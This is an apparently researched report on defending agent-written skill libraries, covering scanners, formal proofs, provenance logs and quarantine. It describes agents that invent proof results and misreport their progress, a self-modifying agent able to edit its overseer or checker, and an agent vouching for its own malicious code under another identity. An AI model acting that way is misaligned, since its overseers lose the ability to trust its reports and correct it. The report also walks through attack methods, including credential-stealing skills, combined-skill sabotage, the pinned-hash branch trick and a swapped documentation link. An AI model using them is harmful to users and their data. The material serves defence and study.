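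An owner who had saved the round-3 library could restore it and lose only the later skills, so Shang and colleagues go too far in calling this damage irreversible. But restoring an old copy works only if the owner notices a decline and knows when it began, and a hidden backdoor may cause no decline. The experiment also can't fully separate inherited errors from crowding, since the ungated agent had 179 skills in its instructions at once. Crowding might explain why 5.6 points stayed lost even after the fuller clean-up.

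The 72% score is also inflated, because the system had learned from those same 50 tasks. On the 25 tasks the system had never used, the gated library raised the score from 32% to 44%, or from 8 tasks to 11. On 200 simpler tasks from another benchmark, the gated library scored 69%, the ungated one 65.5% (seven fewer tasks), and the handwritten skills 57.5%. So the evidence that gating helps is fairly good, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

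The study measures lost performance rather than malice. A skill that switched off certificate checks would pass the trial runs. Only the model's review checks for unsafe operations, and SICA's reviewers approved code with that same flaw. When Shang and colleagues removed the trial runs, the final score fell by 10 points, whereas removing the model's review lowered it by 4. An owner who tuned the gate for performance might therefore weaken the only check that concerns security.

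*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) lists four kinds of check that existing systems use before storage: tests in an isolated environment, review by a model, formal proof and review by a person. Some systems instead judge a skill by how useful it proves later. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) warns that this may let in harmful skills before enough evidence accumulates. The system in *Learning by Doing* (2026) labels a skill provisional while only one group of attempts supports it. It also doesn't count a later success as evidence if only the agent reports it, which is sensible when the agent also wrote the skill.

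If the agent runs a new tool before the gate examines it, the tool can do damage even if the gate later rejects it, as happened with the filter that Wu and colleagues tested. The gate should therefore examine a tool before its first run outside an isolated environment, not just before storage.

### What scanners catch

A scanner assesses a skill without information about who wrote it. The simplest kind searches for suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords. Others use a language model to check whether the skill's behaviour fits its stated purpose.

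*MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, MalSkills, that lists a skill's sensitive operations, traces how data moves between them, and then looks for malicious patterns using both fixed rules and a language model. In one of the paper's examples, the instructions of a skill for troubleshooting remote access tell the agent to prepare a diagnostic folder. A settings file copies the user's cloud credentials into that folder, and a script uploads it. Each step looks reasonable on its own, so a reviewer has to follow the credentials from one file to the next to see the theft.

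*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) relies on patterns, statistics and data tracing, with no language model. *MalSkillBench* compares existing scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular harmless ones. The table includes three of those scanners.

| Scanner | Test set | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkills | 100 malicious, 100 harmless | 92% | 5% |
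| SkillsMetric | 266 malicious, 2,000 harmless | 62% | about 5% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | *MalSkillBench* | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | *MalSkillBench* | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| VirusTotal | *MalSkillBench* | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Rates from different test sets aren't comparable. Cisco's scanner flagged 23% of the harmless skills in the MalSkills study and 37% in *MalSkillBench*. Results also depend on the language model inside the scanner. MalSkills caught only 70 of the 100 malicious skills and flagged 14 harmless ones when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of an OpenAI model.

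Even a low false-alarm rate can be a burden when few skills are malicious. The audit found 157 malicious skills among 98,380. At the rates in the table, MalSkills would catch 144 of them and raise about 4,900 false alarms. In practice, a much larger share of its flags were correct. It flagged 620 of 150,108 skills from public registries, and human reviewers confirmed that 400 of these were malicious, though the number it missed is unknown.

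Detection rates varied widely by type of attack. SkillsMetric caught 93% of the skills that stole data, 42% of those that relied on plain-language instructions, and none of the 11 that destroyed files. A command that deletes a user's project looks the same as one that clears a temporary folder. The percentages are rough because some of these groups are very small and the researchers made most of the malicious samples by inserting attacks into real skills.

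In the detailed results of *MalSkillBench*, the strongest scanner, Sentry's, caught 97.6% of plain-language attacks, although the paper's summary reports that it collapses on them. Most other scanners did sharply worse on these attacks than on those that used code. AI-Infra-Guard, for example, caught 99% of attacks that used code but only 75% of those written purely as instructions.

A scanner can also score well because the test is narrow. VirusTotal caught 88% of the 703 malicious skills that the researchers collected from public sources, because most of them used the same trick of asking the agent to install a fake component. Its detection rate for credential theft was 9%.

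Newer scanners are improving, though not dramatically. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model that can run on the owner's machine. It reports an F1 score of 0.905 on *MalSkillBench*, compared with 0.886 for Sentry's scanner. F1 penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. On a harder set of confirmed real-world attacks, the score was 0.807.

All these tests concern deliberate attacks, so high detection rates don't show that a scanner would catch an agent's own mistakes, such as a missing check.

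### Skills that are harmful only together

A scanner that examines one skill at a time can't see what several skills do in combination. Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, studied attacks that exploit this. In one case, three skills turned the transcript of a company's earnings call into investment advice:

- The first moved warnings about the company's survival into a field for regulatory disclosures.
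- The second gave that field little weight, on the grounds that investors already knew about such matters.
- The third left anything with little weight out of the final memo.

The company had enough cash for 11 weeks. The memo advised investors to buy or hold its shares and didn't mention the problem. Each change has a plausible business reason, and a reviewer who saw only one would have little cause to object.

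Zhu and colleagues built 213 such cases from real skills and ran them in three agents with eight models. The attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time on average, ranging from 76.5% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% with Qwen 3 72B. Scanners that check one skill at a time passed 87% to 94% of the altered skills, at most 4.7 percentage points below their pass rates for the originals. Scanners that check the whole set did little better, passing 82% to 83% of the altered sets.

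These rates partly reflect how the researchers chose the cases. Their system kept only altered skills that had already passed one scanner and attacks that had already worked. The results don't measure how often such attacks occur, but they show that a set of approved skills can still be unsafe. Most of the harm came from the combination, since restoring any one skill in a set of three cut the attacks' success rate to between 13% and 18%.

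Testing skills together can help, and the last step of Verifier-as-Gatekeeper does this for conflicting advice. But a library of 200 skills contains 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three, so nobody can test every combination on every kind of task. Zhu and colleagues had a model summarise what each skill does under which conditions, chain the summaries together and describe a situation in which the result would be harmful. This lowered the share of attacks that passed by more than 30 percentage points when each skill built on the one before. It helped less when the harm came from separate pieces that were combined only in the final output.

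The attacker in this study has to control at least two installed skills, for example by publishing them as a bundle. An agent that writes its whole library already meets that condition. It could also create a harmful combination by accident, because it writes each skill for its own task.

### No procedure can recognise every harmful program

Better scanners will catch more, but no scanner can always give the right answer. Suppose a procedure could correctly decide whether any program is harmful. For any program P, one could write a new program that first runs P in a simulation where it can't affect anything, then deletes the user's files. The new program is harmful if P eventually stops and harmless if P runs forever. The procedure could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of what programs compute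 that some programs have and others lack.

The theorem rules out only a procedure that always answers and is always right. A cautious checker can still reject every program it can't analyse, though this also rejects many harmless ones. An owner can also accept only tools written in a restricted language that is easier to analyse.

For most owners, the more immediate difficulty is defining harm. Even a perfect analysis of the code would not show whether a tool like the one that removed names from customer records is harmful, because that depends on how someone uses it.

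### What a machine-checked proof can guarantee

The owner can require the agent to prove that a tool is safe, so that a checker doesn't have to work this out itself. The owner states a property, and the agent supplies the tool with a proof that it has that property. A separate program, the proof checker, then confirms that every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic and the definition of the programming language. This check is mechanical, although finding the proof can be very hard.

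For the archive-unpacking tool that could overwrite a system file, the owner could require that it write only inside the chosen folder, whatever the archive contains. A proof that the tool meets this requirement covers every possible archive, including one that an attacker designs later, while testing it on a thousand archives shows only what it does with those thousand.

The owner can accept such a proof without trusting the agent. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The owner does have to trust the checker, which is also a compiled program. But one small checker can check the proofs for every tool, so it is a good candidate for the careful rebuilding that diverse double-compiling requires.

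Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies this approach to skills. The property is that a skill never goes beyond its declared permissions, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. Metere uses three methods:

1. An analysis reads the skill's scripts without running them and lists every kind of action they could take. The list may be too long but never too short, so the scripts are safe in this respect if everything on it is permitted.
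2. The model can't be analysed this way, so Metere assumes that it might request anything. A gate between the model and the computer refuses every request outside the declared permissions.
3. A program checks all possible sequences of requests up to a fixed length. With ten permissions, one extra symbol for anything undeclared and eight requests, there are 11^8, or about 214 million, sequences.

The skill includes the resulting evidence, which the agent's software checks again at startup without relying on whoever produced it. Metere's consultancy develops the software and has demonstrated it on a sample skill.

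Until recently, proofs about ordinary software took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library unusual inputs to try to make it crash. For 239 of these, Claude proved that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

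OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof. No person could read that much, but nobody has to, because the checker verifies it. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

The proofs are about the compiled programs, not their source code, so they don't depend on the compiler being trustworthy. If a subverted compiler had added something that could crash one of these programs, the proof would have failed. But a backdoor like Thompson's, which accepts a second password, doesn't crash anything, so a program that contained it could still have the property that Claude proved.

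### What the proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property someone wrote down, and only for the computer it describes. The Anthropic proofs assume a model of the RISC-V processor type and the Linux operating system. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes stating the right property and correctly modelling the environment the code runs in. Their employer sells this kind of work, but the point still holds. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but warns that formally verified systems can have bugs.

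The gap between what is proved and what is safe is most serious when the agent writes both the tool and the property to be proved. Suppose an agent writes a tool that downloads web pages and proves that it always returns exactly what the server sent. The proof can be valid even if the tool never checks the server's certificate. The proof checker would accept it whether the agent left the certificate requirement out of the property by mistake or on purpose.

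Metere's property has a similar weakness, because a skill may declare more permissions than it uses. An agent that writes its own list can include every permission, and the proof will then succeed for almost any tool. Even an accurate list is little evidence of a skill's purpose, since a skill with permission to read files and use the internet could send private files to a stranger without exceeding its permissions.

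The owner, or someone else independent of the agent, should choose the property to be proved. In Anthropic's project, Claude didn't have to invent the property, because the project converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements. Some properties, such as writing only inside one folder, apply to many tools and are short enough for a person to read. Nothing can be proved about most skills written in plain English, because the text has no fixed meaning that a checker could use.

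An agent can also produce something that only looks like a proof. In Lean, a widely used proof language, the word "sorry" skips a step, and an author can add a new axiom, which the checker then takes as true. *FLARE* (2026) uses agents to prove that two versions of an optimisation problem are equivalent, and rejects proofs that contain "sorry" or depend on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that an agent without such controls misjudged its progress and sometimes invented supporting results. The paper's system uses separate programs to check the proof and count the unproved steps.

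The agent must not be able to edit these programs. A self-modifying agent that can edit the checker, as SICA could edit its overseer, can make any proof pass.

### Limiting what a stored tool can do

Some harmful tools will get through inspection, so the owner can also limit the damage by giving each tool only the permissions it needs. The password-stealing skills that Wu and colleagues planted needed access to the computer's settings and the internet. A tool that runs a project's tests often needs neither. If the operating system blocks both, the theft fails even when no scanner recognises the code and the agent copies it under a new name.

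*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, shows how inspection could work for tools that agents write themselves. An agent can draft a skill in a low-trust environment, but has to declare its inputs, outputs, network access and the points where a person must confirm an action. After the skill passes analysis and testing, agents can use it only within those declared limits, so writing a new skill doesn't give an agent new powers. *Learning by Doing* similarly lets an owner require a person's approval for any skill that uses selected tools.

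For this to work, the owner has to treat the agent's declaration as a request and grant permissions separately. A new skill should also start with minimal permissions, even if the agent based it on one that had more. Otherwise a harmful copy could inherit the access that made the original dangerous.

The limits have to cover the agent as well as its scripts, because when a skill consists of instructions, the model reads them and acts with whatever access the agent has. Chen and colleagues note that agents commonly give a skill's text the same authority as the user's commands. They recommend marking such text as less trusted and running skills in an isolated environment with reduced privileges.

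Permissions work best against tools that try to use access their job doesn't require. They are less useful when a tool can do harm with only the access it needs. A download tool needs internet access, so the owner can't block it, and ordinary network permissions don't make the tool check certificates. The owner could instead have the scaffold make every connection and always check the certificate itself. No such rule would have protected the investment memo, because the three skills only read, weighed and summarised text, which they had permission to do.

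## What can hashes, signatures and provenance records show when the agent is the author?

Hashes, signatures and provenance records can show that a stored tool is unchanged, who approved it and how it was made, but not that it is harmless. If an agent wrote the tool, they can show these things only if the signing key, the records and the checking software are kept out of the agent's reach. After something goes wrong, good records also help the owner find other skills that the agent wrote while a bad one was in its context.

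### Four claims about a stored tool

Suppose an agent writes fetch_page, a script that downloads web pages with the certificate check switched off, and the scaffold stores it. A month later, the agent's owner might want evidence for four claims about the file.

| Claim | What supports it | What the owner has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The bytes are unchanged. | A hash recorded at storage and compared at every use | The recorded hash and the program that compares it |
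| A known key approved these bytes. | A signature | Whoever can use the key |
| The file came from a stated process. | A signed provenance record | Whoever observed the process and wrote the record |
| The file is harmless. | None of these | Inspection, tests or a proof of some stated property |

The hash for fetch_page can match, its signature can be valid, and its provenance record can correctly list the agent, the date and the task, even though the script has accepted false certificates since the day the agent wrote it.

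A signature has little value as approval if the agent can use the signing key, because the agent can sign a bad tool and the signature will be valid. The signature can still reveal that someone without the key replaced the file later. Moving the key to another machine doesn't help if that machine signs whatever the agent sends it.

A person's signature doesn't prove careful review either. Jia Tan had the right to publish XZ releases, so checking who had approved the backdoored version would not have exposed the backdoor.

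The owner can also attach and sign evidence about a tool's behaviour, such as test results or a proof. Metere gives each skill one of four labels: unverified, declared, tested or formal. A person must confirm every irreversible action by an unverified skill, but fewer actions once the skill reaches "declared". If an agent could earn that label through its own declaration alone, it could reduce the supervision of its own work. Even "formal" means only that a skill stays within its declared permissions, and fetch_page could do that while accepting false certificates.

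### A pinned version that agents didn't check

Coding agents can install plugins, which are packages of skills and other add-ons, from online marketplaces. A developer can change a plugin after a marketplace has reviewed it, so careful marketplaces use Git to pin the reviewed version. Git identifies each commit, or saved version of a project, by a 40-character hash. The marketplace lists the reviewed commit's hash, and the agent uses Git to fetch that commit.

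AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026 by a company that sells security products for agents, describes a way around this in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. All four requested the pinned commit but never checked which commit they had received. The main version of the attack works like this:

1. A marketplace reviews a harmless commit and pins its hash.
2. Someone who controls the plugin's repository creates a branch, a named line of development, and gives it the pinned hash as its name. The branch contains malicious code.
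3. The agent asks Git for the hash and receives the branch.
4. The agent installs the malicious code, while the marketplace still lists the reviewed hash.

Sakis (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the user doesn't have to click anything if automatic updates are on. The plugin then has the same access as the agent, which is often everything the user can reach.

The attacker must control the repository (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). That may not be hard, since AIR says repository takeovers affected 925 skills and 134,000 agents.

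The malicious commit has a different hash from the reviewed one, so the attack doesn't break the hash itself. The agents used the pinned hash to request a version but didn't check that the commit they received matched it. To check, they would need to use Git to get the hash of the commit now on disk and stop if it differs from the pinned one.

This check has to happen in the agent's software. According to AIR, a marketplace could block the branch trick by accepting only plugins from hosts that forbid such names, which in practice means GitHub. This would exclude other hosts that the agents support, and it wouldn't stop the variant that works on Gemini CLI. By 21 September, Sakis had listed fixes for Claude Code and Codex but none for Copilot. Sakis also reported that Gemini CLI, which Google had discontinued, would not get a fix.

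A private skill library can have the same weakness. If the scaffold finds skills by file name and never compares their hashes, it will run a changed file without a warning. It should hash the exact bytes it is about to run, every time. The recorded hashes and the code that compares them must also stay outside the part of the scaffold that a self-modifying agent can rewrite.

### An unchanged file with a changed link

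AIR showed in June 2026 that someone can change what a skill does without changing its file. Its test skill, brand-landingpage, interviewed users about their brand and offered to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the public file and found no malicious line. The instructions told the agent to treat Stitch's documentation as the "ground truth", install any missing software and avoid bothering the user with technicalities. Hoppe points out that an honest guide to a new tool could contain the same advice. But the documentation link led to a site owned by AIR, not Google.

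AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. It was accepted after a few days, according to The Hacker News (2026). *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill also passed scanners from Cisco and Nvidia. AIR then replaced the page that the skill linked to. Agents that followed the new instructions sent AIR their user's email address and did nothing else.

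AIR says that, by its own count, it "seized control" of more than 26,000 agents. The demonstration collected only email addresses, but the company could have put a command to install malware on the same page.

The skill's hash would have been the same before and after the swap, because the file did not change. A signature on the file would also have remained valid. Neither would have covered the page on AIR's server. Red Hat (2026) describes the same problem with plugins that use tools on an outside server, whose operator can change what the server returns without a commit or a review.

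The owner could store a copy of the linked page with the skill, hash both, and have the agent read only the copy. This would have blocked AIR's swap even if nobody had noticed the false address, because the page changed only after the reviews. But saved documentation goes out of date. The skill also told the agent to make sure it had the latest version of the Stitch software, so the owner would have to choose one version of the software and record its hash too.

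Hoppe mainly advises people to write their own skills. This works less well if an agent writes them. An agent that had read AIR's page might put the same link in a new skill, whose hash and name would have no visible connection to the original skill.

### SLSA, in-toto and Sigstore

Ordinary software projects already use systems such as in-toto to record where their files came from. The project's owner signs a plan that lists each production step and whose key may sign for it. Whoever carries out a step signs a record containing the hashes of the step's inputs and outputs. For a skill, the agent could write the file, a separate service could test it, and a person could approve it. If the agent changed the file after the tests, the file's hash would no longer match the one in the test record.

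SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades how hard it would be to fake a provenance record. At the lowest level, the record only has to exist. At higher levels, the build service has to create and sign the record and keep its signing key away from the code it is building. For agents, the same principle would mean that a separate program records what the agent did and signs the record with a key the agent can't reach.

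Sigstore makes signing more convenient because signers don't have to guard a key for years. They prove their identity, for example by logging in to an email account, and receive a certificate that expires within minutes. A public log records each signature, so people can look for ones they didn't make. But an agent with access to its owner's account could sign as the owner.

### How SkillFortify adapts these ideas

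Skill marketplaces often require much less evidence. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) notes that OpenClaw, a large open-source agent project, let people publish skills without a review, a signature or a list of permissions. In early 2026, a security firm found that 341 of the 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's marketplace were malicious.

Bhardwaj's program, SkillFortify, analyses skills and creates a lockfile, a list that fixes the exact version of each skill and of everything it depends on. The lockfile also includes the results of the analysis and a trust score. Another tool, MCPShield, has a lockfile that contains only hashes, so it can only detect changes.

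The score combines evidence about a skill's provenance, behaviour, community and history. It falls over time if nobody maintains the skill. Scores multiply along a chain of dependencies, so three skills that each contribute 0.9 give a result of about 0.73. Bhardwaj also defines four trust levels modelled on SLSA, from basic provenance to formal verification. The top level goes beyond SLSA, which grades how software was made, not what it does. But the property SkillFortify is designed to prove is close to Metere's, so it has the same gap.

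On a test set of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, SkillFortify caught 250 of the malicious skills and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an F1 score of 96.15%. Bhardwaj reports that tracing how information moves through a skill found nothing that pattern matching alone had missed, yet lists as a contribution that combining the two methods detects attacks pattern matching can't see. The lockfile has fields for signatures, but SkillFortify doesn't create signatures yet. Bhardwaj plans to add signing in a later version.

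Bhardwaj proves that adding positive evidence never lowers a skill's trust score. This is reasonable if the evidence comes from independent people, but an agent could produce much of it alone by passing tests it wrote or reporting that its tool worked. AIR's trial skill also benefited from stars that people had given to other work in the repository. An owner who uses a trust score for agent-written skills should exclude any evidence that the agent can create.

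### What checks on outside skills can't do

Signatures and other checks on outside contributions can keep a planted skill out of a library. Wu and colleagues proved that if a planted skill gets past these checks and an agent reads it, the checks can't make the agent less likely to copy it. Their theorem covers any defence that examines only the skills an attacker submitted and the names of the skills an agent calls, but not a defence that reads what the agent writes.

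The proof compares two runs of the same task, one with the defence and one without. In both runs, the model has the same planted skill and other retrieved skills in its context, and its random choices are the same. At this point the defence has changed nothing that affects the model, so the model writes the same new skill in both runs, including any harmful code it copies from the planted skill.

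If a signature check had kept the planted skills out of half of the tasks where DeepSeek saw them in the main experiment, its overall copying rate would have fallen from 41.8% to 20.9%. DeepSeek would still have copied the harmful code just as often when it saw a planted skill. The check would have reduced the overall rate to zero if the attacker couldn't get any skill signed, and left it at 41.8% if anyone could sign skills.

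The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, but it identifies a gap in the usual approach. It does not cover scanners that read the agent's new skills. Those scanners did badly in Wu and colleagues' tests, but the proof does not rule out one that works better.

### Keeping agent-written skills in quarantine

Wu and colleagues also proposed that a curator independent of the agent sign every skill in the library that the agent can search. New skills written by the agent would go into a quarantine area that the search ignores, so the agent couldn't use a harmful copy there as a model for its next skill.

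Under certain assumptions, the chance that the search returns one of the agent's own harmful copies is negligible, whatever model the agent uses and however the attacker wraps the code. The assumptions are strict:

- The search returns a skill only if the curator has signed its full record and listed that particular stored copy in a log. The log is append-only, which means that the curator can add entries but nobody can change old ones.
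- The agent can't use the curator's key, add entries to the log or get the curator to sign its skills.
- Agent-written skills stay in quarantine for the whole period.
- The agent has no other way to see the contents of quarantined skills.

An agent might easily get around the quarantine by accident. An error message could include part of a quarantined skill, or the agent could open the file with a shell command. An agent with a memory feature might save a description of its new tool, then use that description to write the tool again.

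The proof also doesn't cover how the attacker's original skill got into the searchable part. If that skill stays there, the agent can keep copying it, although those copies don't produce further copies. Neither the gate nor the researchers' earlier filter prevents harm when the agent runs a new tool before storing it.

The biggest drawback is that the agent can't reuse its own work, and that reuse is the main reason to have a skill library. Wu and colleagues suggest that a curator could review quarantined skills and release the good ones. The guarantee would then no longer apply, and safety would depend on how often the curator approves a bad skill.

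They don't analyse this version, but their formula for spread gives a rough idea of what share of harmful copies the curator would have to stop. In the earlier example, each harmful copy led to an average of 1.2 new ones. A curator who stopped more than a sixth of them would bring the average below one, and the spread would tend to die out. At 7.3 new copies, the highest estimate for any of the six models, the curator would have to stop more than 86%. An imperfect curator might therefore be enough to stop the spread, but the copies that got through could still do harm. The calculation also assumes that the curator's mistakes are independent, whereas a disguise that works once will probably work again.

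If an agent writes 50 skills a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the curator needs more than eight hours a day to review them all. A curator under that pressure might start signing skills without reading them.

### What to record about an agent-written tool

An ordinary build record lists the source code and tools that went into a program. A record for an agent-written tool also needs to cover what the model read, since any of it could have influenced the result. A minimal record could contain the following:

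| Entry | What the owner can do with it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the tool and all its files | Check that nobody has changed it |
| Exact versions of the model and scaffold | Find other tools made with a version that turns out to be faulty |
| Hashes of every skill and document in the context | Find tools that may have copied a bad source |
| Tests, their results and who ran them | Repeat the tests and see what they didn't cover |
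| Signature of an approver outside the agent's control | Confirm who accepted these exact bytes |

The list of context has to include web pages, memory files, standing instructions and command output. A separate program should compile it from the text sent to the model. If the agent wrote the list itself, it could leave something out by mistake or on purpose. The owner should also keep copies of the documents, because nobody can reconstruct a deleted web page from its hash.

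Some entries in a provenance record will be less certain than others. For example, a company that uses a model over the internet usually can't hash the weights, so it has to rely on the provider's version name.

The approver needs an identity that the agent can't imitate. In the incident at the UK AI Security Institute, an agent vouched for its own malicious code under another identity, so a second account doesn't prove that a second party was involved.

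The records belong in an append-only log. Each entry can contain the hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks its link to the next. Metere's design links its audit log entries this way. But an agent with full access to the log could change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. The log should therefore be on a system where the agent can't change or delete entries, and the owner should regularly save the latest hash somewhere else. The scaffold should also refuse to load a tool that has no entry, or an agent could bypass the log by storing a tool without recording it.

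### Tracing the descendants of a bad skill

Suppose a library contains six skills, and the log lists which skills were in the agent's context when it wrote each one. The last column shows each skill's true state, which the owner doesn't know at first.

| Skill | Skills in context | Certificate check |
|---|---|---|
| fetch_page | none | switched off |
| read_table | none | not needed |
| download_images | fetch_page | switched off |
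| tidy_names | fetch_page, read_table | not needed |
| check_prices | download_images | switched off |
| draw_chart | read_table | not needed |

The owner finds the fault in fetch_page, searches the log for its hash, and finds download_images and tidy_names. Searching for the hashes of those two leads to check_prices. The owner quarantines all four skills and leaves read_table and draw_chart in use. This removes all three faulty skills, along with a harmless one, tidy_names, which the owner can restore after reading it.

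Now suppose the record for download_images doesn't mention fetch_page, because the agent opened that file with a shell command and the scaffold recorded only skills that came from the library's search. The owner's search now finds tidy_names but misses download_images, and therefore check_prices too. Because of one missing hash, two of the three faulty skills stay in use, and the only descendant in quarantine is harmless. The agent can also keep copying the fault from those two skills.

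A real library would probably lose more harmless skills to quarantine. In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, DeepSeek had a planted skill in its context in about 120 tasks, and 64 of the resulting tools contained the harmful pattern. Quarantining everything written in those tasks would have caught all 64, along with up to 56 tools without the pattern. For gpt-oss-120b, the same rule would have caught 31 harmful tools and up to 89 others.

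The number of suspect skills can grow quickly over several generations. Suppose an agent sees five randomly chosen skills whenever it writes a new one, and a tenth of the library is suspect because it descends from a bad skill. About 41% of the next generation will be written with at least one suspect skill in context (1 − 0.9^5). If the agent writes another generation using only these new skills, the share rises to 93%. Real searches favour related skills, so the descendants should be more concentrated than in this example. Even so, an owner who waits too long may have to review nearly everything or go back to an old copy of the library.

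Deleting only the original skill takes less work but may achieve little, as in the experiment with Verifier-as-Gatekeeper. A reasonable compromise is to quarantine all its descendants and start by reviewing those that the agent uses most or that have the broadest permissions.

The owner should also search for the source of the fault. If fetch_page's record includes a forum post that recommended switching off certificate checks, other skills may have used the same post. Searching for the page's hash will miss some of these skills if the page displays the time or an advertisement, because the hash then changes with every visit. The log should therefore also include the address of each web page.

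Even a complete record can't link faults that arose separately. The same model might switch off the certificate check in two unrelated skills because it encountered an invalid certificate both times. Once the owner knows what the fault looks like, the search should cover every skill in the library and the programs the agent wrote for other people, whether or not they descend from fetch_page.

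## Can an agent's code be checked by having another model rebuild it?

A second model can rebuild an agent's tool from the same specification, and a difference in behaviour between the two versions can expose a flaw. Matching behaviour is weaker evidence that the code is sound, because language models often make the same mistakes. The owner can also run the original model again with nothing changed, but that only tests whether the provenance record is accurate, since anything in the context that misled the model the first time will mislead it again.

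### Repeating the original generation

Suppose a log lists the model and the full prompt that produced fetch_page, the script that downloads web pages without checking certificates. To test the log, the owner runs the same weights with the same prompt, context and random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices). If the model writes the same script byte for byte, the log is very probably right, meaning that nobody swapped the file afterwards and the log doesn't omit a document that changed the result. This test needs the weights, so the owner of an agent that uses a closed model would depend on the provider to run it.

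It is hard to get a language model to write exactly the same text twice. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the highest-scoring one. At temperature zero it always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always give the same text.

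Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which researchers gave a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store these scores with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and it adds numbers in a different order depending on the batch's size. The number of other people using the server can therefore change the scores slightly, which may change the model's choice between two nearly tied tokens.

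A model generates each token based on the ones before it, so one changed token can change everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests alone and then on a busy server. The two texts typically matched for hundreds of tokens, then diverged quickly after the first difference. So if a script comes out differently the second time on an ordinary server, that is not evidence of tampering.

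### What an exact repeat costs

Thinking Machines solved the problem by making the server add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvements.

Making one user's answer repeatable can also slow the server for other users. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens per second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the server had to process the whole batch by the slower method, and the rate fell to 415. Their own system generates tokens at full speed, then rechecks them in groups of a fixed size and regenerates from the first mismatch. It rechecks only the requests marked as needing repeatable answers, and more than half of those need no regeneration.

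Later systems have reduced the slowdown further. *CoRun* (2026) reports 15% to 324% more output than the fixed-order method, and *EigenAI* (2026) reports adding only about 1.8% to response times. Even the slower methods are probably fast enough for an owner who wants to repeat only a few suspicious generations.

Some software that promises repeatable output doesn't fully deliver it. Qin, Du and colleagues (*Vosti*, September 2026) tested four configurations of the repeatable modes in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. With a Llama model, three of the four gave identical scores in every comparison, but none did with a Gemma model. A tiny difference in scores often leaves the chosen token unchanged, but in a long script, a single near-tie between tokens can be enough to change the code.

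Qin and colleagues built a replacement, Vosti, that matched in all 5,488 of their comparisons, and they proved that its output doesn't depend on the other requests. The guarantee assumes the same hardware and settings, and Vosti currently runs on a single graphics processor. The researchers also point out that repeatable output isn't necessarily correct, since a program that always returned zero would be repeatable.

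The agent's environment also has to behave the same way each time. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), 70 of 94 recorded coding-agent runs gave the same results at every step when replayed. The others printed values that change each time, such as random identifiers. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends freezing the environment and warns that stored replies aren't enough if the agent asks a new question during the replay.

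### Verifying a generation despite small differences

A verifier can tolerate some rounding differences. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the verifier runs the provider's finished text through a trusted copy of the model, using the same random seed, and works out which token the model should have picked at each position. Because the verifier follows the provider's text instead of generating its own, one early difference doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

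More than 98% of tokens match when the provider is honest. When a token doesn't match, the verifier measures how far it scored below the expected one. A small gap suggests rounding, while a large one suggests another cause. With 300 tokens, Karvonen and colleagues could reliably tell when a provider had heavily compressed the weights to cut costs. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When they allowed for several kinds of hardware, the basic method couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in one of the three models. *IMMACULATE* (2026) similarly relies on the fact that substituting a model shifts the scores systematically, whereas rounding doesn't.

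These methods work best against a provider that uses the wrong model or settings throughout. An attacker who changes one word of a script, such as True to False, would barely affect an average over 300 tokens. The verifier should therefore also look at each unusually wide gap separately. Karvonen and colleagues similarly suggest watching for rare large deviations alongside the average.

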